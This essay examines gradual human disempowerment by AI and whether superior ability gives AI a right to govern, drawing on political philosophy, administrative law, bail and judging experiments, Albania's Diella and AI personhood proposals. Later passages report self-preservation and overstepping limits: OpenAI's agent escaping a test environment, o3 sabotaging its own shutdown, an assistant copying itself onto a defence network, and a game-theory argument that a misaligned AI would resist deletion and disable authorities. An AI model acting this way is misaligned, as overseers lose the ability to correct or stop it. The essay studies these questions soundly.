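1. Economies, states and cultures give people roughly what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will go on doing so.
2. People keep these systems in line deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also indirectly, because the systems need human work and thought.
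3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The damage spreads from one system to another, as when companies use their wealth to shape regulation.
6. If all the systems drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence what happens, perhaps permanently.

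None of this requires a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that plots to take power. The argument depends mostly on the indirect influence in the second step. About 60% of American national income pays for labour. A government that relies on taxes from workers needs them to be educated, healthy and fairly cooperative, and it needs soldiers and police officers, who can refuse orders. Political scientists have observed that *rentier states*, which rely on revenue from oil or similar sources, depend less on their citizens and can ignore them more easily. Kulveit and colleagues think the same could happen to a state funded by taxes on AI profits.

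Elections might continue throughout. Politicians would still pass laws, but they would ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law says. They would keep formal authority over the country but no longer have effective authority.

The third step is the easiest to doubt. Retired people do little paid work, yet governments court them because they vote. Norway remained a democracy after it found oil. Both examples suggest that voting can protect people whose labour the state doesn't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on other people's work, and that no state has ever run without human work. Both points are true, but the second also means there is little direct evidence for the third step.

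Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the scenario includes only feedback that makes things worse, whereas in real societies people notice what is happening, organise and fight back. There are already signs of this. Castro cites a survey in which 57% of Americans opposed building a data centre in their community, though many may have been thinking of their electricity bills. Kulveit and colleagues expect resistance, but they think companies would use their growing wealth to overcome it.

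Jedlička's objection makes permanent disempowerment less certain, but it gives little support to the assumption that humans keep the final say, because people who have to fight to get their authority back have already lost it for a time.

### Why authority is hard to take back

Competition can make it hard to keep humans in charge of final decisions. Suppose a lender's AI decides a million loan applications a year, and the lender pays staff $30 to check each decision, or $30m in total. If the checks prevent only $10m of losses, a rival that drops them saves a net $20m and can offer cheaper loans. The first lender will find it hard to keep the checks, even if borrowers as a group would prefer them. A law that binds every lender solves this problem within one country, but countries also compete with each other.

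AI developers face the same pressure. Constantin reports that OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a closed test environment, and that the company said the pause hurt its competitive position. The pause is good evidence that a company can stop, and the competitive harm explains why OpenAI wants shared rules before it has to pause again.

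Dependence on AI is another obstacle to humans keeping the final say. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, Claude wrote more than 90% of the company's code in September. Engineers who lost such a tool could surely write more than the remaining tenth themselves, but they would also have to maintain a lot of code that none of them had written.

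Lost skills take the longest to restore. Kulveit and colleagues expect people to stop investing in a skill as soon as they think AI will replace it, which may be well before it does. Suppose a country has 1,000 radiologists who each work for 30 years, so about 33 retire each year. The country stops training new ones because it expects AI to take over. After 15 years, 500 are left and the government restarts training. If training takes ten years, only about 167 of the original radiologists will still be working when the first new ones qualify.

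Legislation can be slow too, as most EU member states have shown with the Product Liability Directive. Legislators can move much faster in an emergency (Britain passed its Coronavirus Act in under a week in March 2020), but they first have to agree that there is one, which brings back the problem of recognising the moment. Even then, a law requiring hospitals to have radiologists read every scan achieves little when there are only 167 radiologists.

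### What slows the handover

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor take a calmer view in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They compare AI to electricity, which changed factories only over several decades, as owners rebuilt them and reorganised the work. A developer can release a new model in a day, but a hospital has to test it, train its staff, rewrite its contracts and satisfy regulators. On this view, institutions control the pace of adoption, and people have time to correct mistakes.

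The law also creates barriers to handing decisions to AI. Some decisions require a licensed professional or a human director, and deployers hesitate to delegate decisions they may be liable for. An AI cannot own a company or hold property in its own name.

This reply is convincing for medicine and aviation, where adoption is slow and regulators are strict, but less so for programming, if Anthropic's figure is representative. It also addresses how quickly humans hand over decisions more than whether they eventually do. A hospital could take ten years to introduce an AI and still end up with radiologists who sign whatever it reports.

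The owner of a system can still withdraw it, as Waymo did when it paused its driverless freeway rides. That authority may be enough when a system fails badly, but withdrawing a good system does harm. In the running example, switching off the AI means 30 more missed bleeds per 1,000, rising to 48 once a later version misses only 2. As the AI improves, the hospital keeps the power to withdraw it but has less reason to do so. Kolt adds that people may become unable to disable agents more capable than themselves, but for hospital software the harm from withdrawal will be an obstacle long before that.

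### The dispute of November 2026

In late November 2026, the leaders of AI companies argued in public about whether people should want to keep the final say. On 25 November, Mills reported, citing unnamed people familiar with internal discussions, that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. According to the report, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others think it would be unreasonable, and perhaps wrong, for people to keep control once AI is demonstrably better at curing diseases or averting disasters. Whether greater ability justifies authority is a separate question from whether people will keep control.

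The report also quoted Amodei's past remarks. In February he said "we really want to turn it over" to AI in "life-critical, safety-critical cases." He has also said that in many cases people will want to stay in charge even if they make worse decisions.

Amodei replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* that Amodei called letting AI govern society "a terrible idea" but had mixed views on letting it complete tasks such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software from start to finish. He accepted that some uses might have to slow down or stop, for example if AI builds its successors with too little supervision. Axios stood by its report.

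The report and the denial are easier to reconcile than their tone suggests, because someone can want AI to drive every car and still want voters to choose the government. But The Straits Times notes that Amodei did not address his earlier remarks, and some "life-critical" decisions, such as which patient gets a scarce organ, look like both a task and an act of government.

Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Altman said he wanted people "to have the agency over the future", and at a conference that month he too called a gradual handover a "terrible idea". Castro suggests the executives may disagree less in practice than their rhetoric implies. Amodei accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control without changing their products, and Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, sided with him.

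In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its models, according to a report that month in THE Journal, an education technology magazine. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. It requires models to accept being shut down, and to fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training, and a revised version is meant to guide development from 2027. The code would help an owner who wants to stop a system, but it would do little for a reviewer with 30 seconds per scan, because people may still lack the time to check an obedient AI's work.

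Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told an audience at Harvard in October that many in the industry regard AI control of institutions as inevitable, though not necessarily good, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Expecting an outcome can help bring it about. Jedlička gives the example of a sound bank that fails because its customers expect it to fail and withdraw their money. Similarly, a hospital that expects to stop needing radiologists may stop training them and then become dependent on the AI.

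### A million small tasks

Amodei's distinction is clear enough for a single car journey but harder to apply to a lender whose AI decides a million loan applications a year. Each decision is a limited task of the kind people seem happy to delegate.

Suppose 100,000 of the applications each year come from small rural towns, and that human loan officers used to refuse 30% of them, while the AI refuses 32%. The extra refusals all concern borderline applicants, so an officer who read any one of the files would find the decision reasonable. Together they come to 2,000 a year, and if the average loan is $150,000, the towns lose $300m of credit annually. A government that proposed to cut rural lending by that much would have to defend the plan in parliament, but nobody proposed this cut, and perhaps nobody knows about it.

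Kolt warns of this kind of harm, in which agents make huge numbers of quick decisions that are harmless individually but destructive together. Artzt and deVadoss, a lawyer and an AI researcher, add in *Agentic AI Is acting, but the law still assumes humans* that when several agents work in a chain, one agent can pass an error to the next as established fact.

Human lenders can harm a region too, and some have done so deliberately. But a court or a journalist can question the people who set a deliberate policy. Without such a policy, the different habits of hundreds of loan officers partly cancel out, while a single model has the same bias in every case.

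Whether an AI is governing therefore depends less on the size of each task than on whether people set the rules, see the combined results and can change them. A board that chooses the lending criteria, reviews refusals by region every quarter and can reverse a shift keeps its authority, even if no human reads a single application. If the AI adjusts the criteria itself and the board looks only at profits, the AI is making credit policy for the rural towns, even though the board delegated only decisions on individual loans.

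If the law required a human to review individual files, the reviewer would probably miss the problem. A sample of 1,000 rural files would contain about 20 extra refusals on average, which could easily be chance. All 100,000 files contain 2,000 extra refusals, which is far too many to be chance, and anyone with the totals could see the excess.

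## Whether superior ability gives a right to decide

People can lose the final say without ever choosing to give it up, but some would give it up on purpose. The view that Axios attributed to some Anthropic employees in November 2026 rests on something like this argument:

1. Decisions should go to whoever makes them best.
2. AI makes a growing number of decisions best.
3. So AI should make those decisions.

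The second premise can be tested by measurement, and it already holds for some narrow tasks. The first is a claim about who may give orders to whom, and philosophers have argued about it since Plato proposed that philosophers should rule. It seems like common sense when a patient is choosing a surgeon, but it is much less obvious when the decision binds people who never chose the decision-maker.

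### Knowing best and being in charge

In *Democratic Authority*, the philosopher David Estlund (2007) describes the *expert/boss fallacy*, which is to infer from people's knowledge that they have authority, meaning the moral power to require things of others by commanding them. He asks, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" A doctor who knows that a patient needs an operation is not allowed to operate if the patient refuses, because the right to operate comes mainly from the patient's consent.

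Most people have never consented to their government, so Estlund needs another basis for political authority. He argues that a justification for power must be acceptable to every reasonable point of view, including mistaken ones. Even if the pope knew God's will, that would not justify forcing atheists to live by Catholic doctrine. Estlund disregards some objections, such as those of people who think their race should rule others.

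In a 2006 online debate in Cato Unbound, Estlund used this argument against the economist Bryan Caplan, who favoured giving economists more power over policy. Caplan replied in *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* that "because I know best" is a better reason than "because there are more of us". That is a fair point against people who defend democracy only on the grounds that the majority is larger, but Estlund thinks democracy has authority because it does better than a coin flip and is the most accurate procedure that all reasonable people could accept. Similarly, a jailer may not free a convict he believes innocent, because a jury trial is fairly reliable even though it sometimes fails.

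Estlund's standard would seem to favour letting an AI make some kind of decision if every reasonable person could accept that it did so more accurately. An AI that decides when to close a flood barrier might meet that condition, but one that sets tax rates probably wouldn't, because people disagree about what taxes are for.

### Authority as a service

Joseph Raz, a legal philosopher, was more willing to base authority on expertise. Peter (2019) explains in *Legitimate Political Authority and Expertise* that Raz thought an authority legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following its orders than by judging for themselves. They then follow the order instead of weighing those reasons again.

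Airliners already carry a machine with this kind of authority. When two aircraft are about to collide, their warning systems coordinate to direct one crew to climb and the other to descend. Over southern Germany in 2002, one crew followed its system and descended. The other crew's system directed it to climb, but the crew followed a human controller's instruction to descend. The aircraft collided and 71 people died. Pilots now have to follow the system in almost all circumstances, even if a controller contradicts it.

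The warning system's accuracy is only part of the reason to obey it. The philosopher Stephen Darwall argued against Raz that a financial expert who knows exactly how you should save for retirement still has no right to order you to do it. Raz conceded that expertise supports authority only together with something else, such as the need to coordinate, which the two crews failed to do.

Raz's theory would therefore permit AI authority where people do better by obeying and have a reason to want a single decision-maker. They must also be able to tell that they are doing better, which is hard when the AI's job is to prevent something rare. Suppose a pandemic has a 2% chance of starting in any year, and a government gives an AI power over borders and laboratories in the hope of halving that risk. The chance of twenty years without a pandemic is about 82% if the AI halves the risk and 67% if it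 does nothing, so twenty such years would be very weak evidence about whether the AI deserves its power.

Peter thinks expertise can justify political authority where it is robust enough, but that people can often reasonably dispute claims to expertise about complex political questions. This is a problem for an AI that governs, even if its forecasts are excellent.

### Guardians and masters

The political scientist Robert Dahl used the word *guardianship* for rule by people who supposedly know best. He argued that no group had ever shown the knowledge and virtue the job requires. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) suggests that a superintelligent system might meet the knowledge requirement, so the rest of Dahl's case would have to stand without the objection about knowledge.

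Much of Dahl's argument against guardianship also applies to AI. Governing means trading goals against each other, such as safety against cost, and being better at engineering or forecasting does not tell anyone how much weight each goal deserves. Citizens would also need some way to distinguish a virtuous guardian from one that behaves well only while being watched. Dahl accepted that citizens may delegate decisions to experts, provided they can take them back. He could accept an AI authority on the same condition, but it is hard to meet if people lose the skills they would need to take over again.

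Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, focuses on power rather than knowledge. In his view, a person is unfree if someone else *could* interfere with them at will, even if that never happens. A slave is therefore unfree even under a kind master, and a benevolent AI that nobody could overrule would likewise dominate people. Under Pettit's theory, an AI could legitimately hold power only if the people it governed shared control over it and could effectively contest what it did.

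None of these four thinkers accepts the first premise as it stands, but none of their theories rules out AI authority altogether.

### Whether governing requires similar minds

Rost, who runs an organisation that studies the governance of advanced AI, argues that such theories rest on an unstated assumption that the rulers and the ruled have roughly comparable minds. Otherwise citizens could not follow the reasons for a decision, judge a ruler's record or recognise an abuse of power.

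To test this, Rost imagines a superintelligent system with a limited constitutional role, such as checking whether countries comply with a treaty. Human institutions can override or dissolve it and must periodically renew its mandate. Rost also assumes the system at least tries to do its job. The table shows Rost's six tests, the existing institution that illustrates each, and the result for the imagined system.

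| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Result for a superintelligent authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Can citizens follow and accept the reasons for its decisions? | Sentencing software | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability | Does it have to explain itself and face consequences? | Central banks | Depends on technical progress |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators, who had a six-month limit | Depends on technical progress |
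| Non-domination | Can people contest and control it? | European Commission | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it decide only what lower levels of government cannot? | National parliaments' right to object to EU bills | Fails, but better design may help |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it fails? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Fails, but better design may help |

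The system fails on subsidiarity because its role would keep expanding as it succeeded. Legislators who saw it do well in one field would give it another, and each step would be democratic. Independent courts that enforced the limits of its mandate might prevent this. Several AI systems that check one another might keep a single failure from causing everything else to fail.

Rost thinks better design cannot fix the other two failures, which concern legitimacy and non-domination. Rost distinguishes reasoning that people cannot inspect because they lack the tools from reasoning that no human mind could follow even with full access. Engineers may solve the first problem, but nobody has explained what would count as justifying a decision to people who cannot understand the justification. The usual remedy for domination is to reform an institution or replace its officials, but that doesn't help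 if the domination comes from the gap in ability itself.

Rost also expects safeguards to weaken together if an AI is far more capable than its overseers, because they all depend on the overseers' ability to judge its performance. A central bank, by contrast, can be secretive and still have to answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders.

The argument is partly circular. Rost calls a gap in ability "radical" once overseers can no longer evaluate the AI well enough to keep the usual safeguards working, so the claim that safeguards fail when the gap is radical follows from the definition. Rost answers a different charge of circularity, that tests taken from democratic theory were bound to reject a superintelligent ruler, by pointing out that existing institutions get mixed results on those tests. Rost doesn't specify in that reply how large a gap must be to count as radical.

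Whether superior ability gives an AI a right to decide probably depends on the task as much as on the AI, because checking a decision can be far easier than making it. Someone who could never work out a timetable for 500 trains can still check that no two of them are due on the same stretch of track at the same time. An overseer could still check the timetables of a vastly more capable AI, but might be unable to check the foreign policy decisions of one that was only somewhat more capable.

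### What central banks prove

Democracies let central banks make decisions that affect every mortgage in the country, even though most voters and many legislators couldn't follow the models the banks use to set interest rates. This looks like a counterexample to Rost's claim.

Rost replies that the gap between legislators and central bankers is limited, because legislators have staff economists, can question the bank's leaders, and can see whether inflation is on target. That is true, but it concedes that a legislator can compare a 2% target with 6% inflation without having a mind like the central banker's. The legislator needs only a clear goal and a visible result. Central banks are therefore a counterexample to the strong claim that the governed must be able to follow the reasoning of those who govern.

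Even when most people can't evaluate an authority's decisions, someone independent of it may still need to be able to. For example, if inflation reaches 6% and a central bank blames oil prices, only economists outside the bank can say whether that is a good excuse. Other AI systems might be able to check an AI authority's decisions in the same way, as long as they don't share its mistakes.

The example of central banks also doesn't support the argument for transferring power to whoever decides best. Central bankers set interest rates because a law gave them that job, and the same law can take it away. Forecasting inflation better than the bank does not give a professor the right to set rates. Estlund argues similarly in *On Bosses* (Cato Unbound, 2006) that bosses can be legitimate, but that they need a better justification than knowing best.

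### What the law requires of expert agencies

Administrative law, which governs public agencies, has long dealt with experts who know more than their overseers. Caputo (2025), in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?*, looks to it for rules on letting AI systems help regulate AI. American agencies usually understand their fields better than Congress or the courts do, and they sometimes drift from the purpose Congress gave them. Caputo compares this drift to misalignment in AI.

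When Congress delegates power, it must give the agency an *intelligible principle* to follow. The Supreme Court set this requirement in 1928, in a case about a law that let the president adjust tariffs to match differences in production costs. The rule is lenient, and the court has not struck down a statute for breaking it since 1935. In recent years the court has been stricter about "major questions" of great economic or political importance, requiring Congress to delegate power over them explicitly.

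The agency must also give its real reasons, not justifications it thought of later. When it makes rules, it usually has to publish a proposal and consider the public's comments. Courts then review whether it looked at the evidence and explained its decision, even if the judges could not have made the technical decision themselves. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned an agency's decision to drop a rule that required cars to have either airbags or automatic seat belts. The agency had doubts about the belts, but it had never explained why it didn't require airbags instead.

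Caputo would treat AI similarly. People would give it limited tasks with clear instructions, and it would have to explain its choices and respond to public comments. For example, an AI could propose how capable a new model must be before its developer has to run a full set of safety tests, and an accountable person would accept or reject the proposal. An AI could also decide where to send a limited number of testers who look for dangerous weaknesses, but a person would have to approve any large shift. Caputo suggests that humans should design the most critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous military AI, or at least closely supervise any AI that designs them.

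This is a sensible way to divide the work, and Caputo presents it as preliminary. Its weakest part is the duty to give reasons. A court that doubts an agency's explanation can examine the agency's records. But as the Law Commission warned, an AI's explanation may not accurately describe how it reached its answer, so a court that reviews the explanation may not be reviewing the actual reasons for the decision. Caputo hopes that tools for inspecting AI models will eventually reveal more about their reasons than anyone can learn about an official's.

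The airbag case also depended on judges noticing an obvious alternative that the agency had ignored. Judges may be unable to do that if the AI considers thousands of alternatives and wrongly dismisses one that is obvious only to another AI.

### Whether American law lets an algorithm decide

Cary Coglianese and David Lehr concluded in *Regulating by Robot* (2017) that existing law comfortably allows American agencies to let machine-learning systems make decisions, provided they use them responsibly. An algorithm can only learn if somebody states its objective in precise mathematical terms, so that objective is more definite than the principles most agencies get from Congress. Courts decide how much procedure a person is owed by weighing what the person stands to lose, the risk of error and the burden of extra safeguards. An accurate algorithm reduces the risk of error.

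Coglianese and Lehr's argument fits a system that predicts one thing, such as whether a factory will break pollution rules, but it fits a modern language model less well. Officials can instruct such a model to "act in the public interest", but that is no more precise than the instructions Congress gives agencies, and nobody can specify mathematically how the model will interpret it. Coglianese and Lehr also rely on human officials to choose the objective and remain responsible for the result, so even on their view the algorithm's authority comes from those officials. Some courts may also ask whether a decision requires a human mind, as the Australian judges did in Pintarich's case.

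### An AI that sets bail

Bail is a good test of the argument for transfer because the judge mostly has to predict whether a defendant will return to court. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained an algorithm on several years of New York City cases. They estimated that it could cut missed court dates by up to 24.7% while jailing the same number of people, or jail up to 41.9% fewer people with no more missed court dates.

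Suppose judges in a city see 10,000 defendants a year and jail 3,000 of them before trial. Of the 7,000 they release, 15%, or 1,050, fail to return to court. If the algorithm does as well as in New York, the city can have about 260 fewer missed court dates, 1,257 fewer people in jail, or a smaller reduction in both. The algorithm predicts better than the judges, but someone still has to decide how many missed hearings are worth one person's freedom, and the algorithm has no superior ability to make that judgment. A legislature could make it and leave the predictions to the algorithm, much as legislatures set a central bank's goals and let the bank decide how to meet them.

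The algorithm's record would be harder to check than a central bank's. The city sees whether released defendants return to court, but it never learns what the jailed ones would have done. If the algorithm wrongly rated some group as dangerous, members of that group would stay in jail and the error would never be discovered. The city could release a few borderline defendants at random to find out, if the public would accept that.

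Courts have so far kept such software in an advisory role. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Wisconsin's highest court let sentencing judges consult COMPAS, a program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limits and did not let the score determine the sentence. Rost points out that nobody could examine how COMPAS worked because its developer claimed a trade secret, and that later research found it no more accurate than untrained volunteers. COMPAS therefore satisfies neither the first nor the second premise of the argument.

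If an AI system is more accurate, a legislature could copy Washington State's rule on health insurance and let the system order release but not detention. A judge would hear the case of every defendant the system recommended jailing. A mistaken release is more serious than a mistaken approval of treatment, since the defendant may hurt someone. But the rule would keep a person answerable for detention, the decision that most needs justifying to the defendant, and would still get some people out of jail sooner.

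### An AI that writes judgments

No later event shows whether a judge read an ambiguous contract correctly, so these readings can't be scored the way bail predictions can. The law professor Eugene Volokh proposed another test in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). Human judges and an AI would write opinions on the same cases, and a panel of experts would assess them without knowing who wrote which. Volokh thinks that if the AI's opinions were at least as persuasive as the human judges', people should be willing to accept it as a judge. In his view, they should care about the quality of the opinions rather than how the AI produced them.

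One objection to Volokh's test is that an AI may be better at persuading than at judging. A skilled advocate can write a convincing opinion for either side, and so can a language model. The test would be stronger if the panel also read the best opinion another AI could write for the opposite result. Still, persuasion has one advantage over accuracy as a standard, because an opinion that persuades readers with very different outlooks gives the losing side reasons it could accept, which is closer to what Estlund requires.

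Recent experiments show how hard it is to define better judging. In *Judge AI* (2025), Eric Posner and Shivam Saran gave the language model GPT-4o a simulated war-crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The researchers varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether precedent supported the lower court's ruling. The judges responded to sympathy but not to precedent, and the model did the opposite. In a 2026 follow-up, *Silicon Formalism*, the newer GPT-5 made no legal errors in a case about which state's law applied to a car accident, while human judges often departed from the law.

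People can accept the experiments and still disagree about whether the AI is already the better judge, because they disagree about what judges should do. Those who think judges should apply the law as written will conclude that it is, while those who think judges should soften the law when it produces an unjust result will conclude that it is not. Measuring the AI's performance cannot show which view of judging is right.

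Much of this difficulty goes away when both parties consent to who decides their case. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced an AI arbitrator for certain construction disputes argued entirely on paper. Both sides have to agree to use it, and a human arbitrator reviews the result. This can suit two building firms that want a quick and cheap answer, but consent doesn't solve the problem in criminal courts, where defendants can't choose their judge.

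### Albania's virtual minister

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI called Diella would join the government as a minister and make public tenders "100% incorruptible". DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains that Diella had been a digital assistant on a government website. The constitution requires ministers to be natural persons, and the president's list of ministers did not include Diella. A presidential decree instead made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister". A month later, DW found no evidence that Diella was making real decisions.

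On 8 October 2026, the Constitutional Court rejected a request by thirty-nine opposition members of parliament to strike down the relevant parts of two decrees. According to its announcement, published in Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026), the court held that a technological tool cannot create, extend, transfer or replace public powers. It also found that it could not review the decrees, since they created no new powers, the members of parliament had no standing to bring a dispute between branches of government, and no actual office-holder was involved. The decrees remain in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) notes.

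The court published its full reasons on 9 November. Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the finding that the virtual minister is an AI program without legal capacity, so the rules on who may become a minister don't apply to it. The government won on this ground. The court described Diella as a tool for processing data in public procurement and tenders. Two judges dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional.

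Diella has kept the title of minister since the ruling. Kalemi (2026), in *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a report for Albania's public broadcaster, used it on 17 November, when the government presented a new system for central purchasing. According to *Modeli i ri i Prokurimit të Përqendruar*, a government page from the Media and Information Agency, Rama said at the presentation that technology would support every step but people would still make the decisions. He also said that Diella would oversee the writing of technical specifications, the calculation of spending limits and the evaluation of bids.

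Those steps can decide who wins a contract. If the specifications call for a lorry that only one dealer sells, the official who signs at the end has formal authority over a choice that is already made. Diella has no legal power of its own, so effective authority could pass to the people who build and configure it, and they need as much scrutiny as any minister. ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) reports that investigators are examining an alleged bid-rigging scheme at the agency that developed Diella.

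## Making the AI itself answerable

Albania's Constitutional Court could treat Diella as a tool because people remain responsible for what it does. Some legal scholars doubt that this approach will still work when AI agents run for months without supervision, and want the law to deal with the AI directly. People often confuse three proposals for doing so. Suppose a hospital's AI agent orders a counterfeit batch of medicine that harms patients.

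| Proposal | The agent's position in law | What the patients can do |
|---|---|---|
| Legal personhood | It owns property, makes contracts and answers lawsuits | Sue the agent and collect from its bank account |
| Legal duties without rights | It has to obey certain laws but owns nothing | Ask the authorities to take it out of use, and sue the hospital for money |
| Registered identity | It remains an object, with a number that leads to a person or company | Look up the number and sue the hospital |

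### From trustees to electronic persons

The American law professor Lawrence Solum took up the first proposal in *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (1992). He asked whether an AI could serve as a trustee, who manages money for someone else, and whether it could claim constitutional rights. A trustee who mismanages the money has to repay the loss, which an AI with no money of its own cannot do. Solum thought insurance might solve that problem.

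In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. The following year, more than 150 experts objected in an open letter, arguing that the Parliament overestimated what robots could do and that no existing model of legal personhood fits a robot. They said that a robot with the legal status of a human would have human rights, and that the model used for companies relies on humans to direct them. The Commission did not adopt the idea, and in 2020 the Parliament itself concluded that AI systems did not need legal personality.

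### Whether an AI should be a legal person

In *From Slaves to Synths?*, Chesterman (2026), a law professor in Singapore, distinguishes two reasons for treating something as a person. One is usefulness, which explains why thousands of shareholders can own a factory through a single company. The other is moral worth, which explains why the law came to recognise people it had once treated as property. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI a person today, but that none has to or should.

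Chesterman's main practical objection is that companies could hide behind AI systems that are legal persons. If a driverless car were a legal person, its manufacturer could tell an injured pedestrian to claim from the car, which owns nothing. An AI also does not need to be a legal person to do business, since American law already accepts contracts that software makes for its user. As for moral worth, Chesterman sees no evidence that any AI is conscious, though he would reconsider if some appeared. He notes that people readily attribute feelings to machines with eyes, voices or names.

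*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a society can take apart, and doesn't try to establish what a person really is. A society could, for example, make an AI subject to sanctions without giving it a vote. The law already splits the bundle for infants, who have rights but almost no duties.

Leibo and colleagues' best example is an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it then causes harm, the victims may have nobody to sue. They compare the agent to a ship whose owner hides behind foreign shell companies. Under maritime law, a court can arrest the ship and sell it to pay the claim. A court could similarly seize the agent's money or stop its software.

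However, Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, point out that suing a ship does not make it a person. An 1828 American case was called *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine*, but the wine had no rights or duties. Such lawsuits let courts reach property whose owners are absent or unknown. This supports the practical part of the ship comparison but weakens the case for personhood. If courts can seize an ownerless ship without treating it as a person, legislators could let them seize an ownerless agent's bank account in the same way.

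Alexander and colleagues also separate two meanings of "legal person". One covers entities that the law creates and can dissolve, such as companies. The other covers human beings, whom the law recognises as having basic rights, including life and freedom from slavery. Closing down an AI would be like winding up a company if it were a person in the first sense, but might be killing if it were a person in the second, and owning it would then be slavery. They think the law can still manage today's disputes while treating AI as an object, but they expect contradictions later, for example when people want to marry companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

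The proposals below involve personhood only in the company sense, so they don't depend on whether an AI can suffer.

### What a liable AI would need

Suing an AI achieves little unless the AI has something to lose, the court can tell which AI caused the harm, and the prospect of losing changes what the AI does.

Liability deters an AI, like a company, only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose an agent can gain $5,000 by breaking a safety rule, with a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of damage that a court traces to it. Liability deters the agent only if it has more than $50,000 to lose, so a law that made agents liable would also have to require them to hold minimum assets or insurance.

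Identifying which AI is responsible is harder. *How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which someone lets an AI assistant improve a slow internet connection. The assistant creates seventeen copies of itself and consults several other companies' models. Three months later the FBI arrives, because one of the agents had connected the house to a defence contractor's network. Some of the agents no longer exist, and nobody can say which agent approved the connection, or even how many separate agents there were.

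Copies make it difficult to punish an AI effectively, because the penalty has to reach whatever has the goals. Arbel and colleagues illustrate this with identical twins, one of whom always gets the blame. If the twins don't care about each other, punishing the innocent one will not deter the guilty one. If each is content as long as either succeeds, a court has to punish both. Copies of an AI could be like either pair of twins. New versions raise a similar question, because an agent whose model, instructions and memory have changed enough may no longer have the goals of the one that did the harm.

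Arbel and colleagues think that at least some models already act as if the survival of their copies matters to them. They cite tests by Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. A fine on one copy may therefore do little to deter an AI that expects other copies to carry on its work.

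Deterrence may be the easiest condition to meet. It requires only that an agent is less able to achieve its goals when it has less money and computing power, and that it takes this into account. Agents already change their plans when a method becomes too expensive. Sparrow's objection that a machine cannot suffer therefore does not rule out deterrence.

Arbel and colleagues would meet all three conditions with a company that humans own and AIs run, which they call an algorithmic corporation, or *A-corp*. It would hold money, make contracts and answer lawsuits. An AI manager would act for it with a digital key, and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. Whatever an AI did with these permissions would count as the company's act, so a court wouldn't need to work out how many AIs were involved. A public record would name the human owners.

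The three scholars expect the manager to guard the key carefully, because an AI with different goals could use it to waste the company's money. A-corps that choose their AIs badly would go bankrupt. Over time, the survivors should behave like single agents with stable goals, and fines can deter such agents.

This is an ingenious way around the problem of counting AIs, but it relies on managers that care about the company's future. The threat of a fine next year will not deter an agent that only has to finish a task by Friday, because it has no use for money after that. The bankruptcies that eliminate bad A-corps could also do a lot of harm, much of it to people who never dealt with the company.

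### A game between people and a misaligned AI

In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue for giving some AIs rights in order to protect people. They mean AIs that have goals partly in conflict with their owners', can anticipate what people will do, and are strong enough that neither side could be sure of winning a fight. They consider today's systems too weak to qualify because people can switch them off.

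Under present law, such an AI belongs to a company that may delete or retrain it at any time. The company has good reason to, since the same computers could run an AI that serves it better. The AI cannot achieve its goals if it is deleted, so it has a reason to resist. Because the authorities would help the company, the AI also has a reason to disable them and anyone else who might help. People who realise this have even more reason to act against the AI first.

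Salib and Goldstein describe this as a game. In the table, the first number in each cell is the AI's payoff and the second is the humans', in arbitrary units. "Attack" means any attempt to permanently stop the other side from pursuing its goals, including shutting the AI down. In the middle column, humans exploit the AI instead of destroying it.

| What happens | Present law | A right not to be shut down | Rights to trade |
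|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 1,000 / 1,000 |
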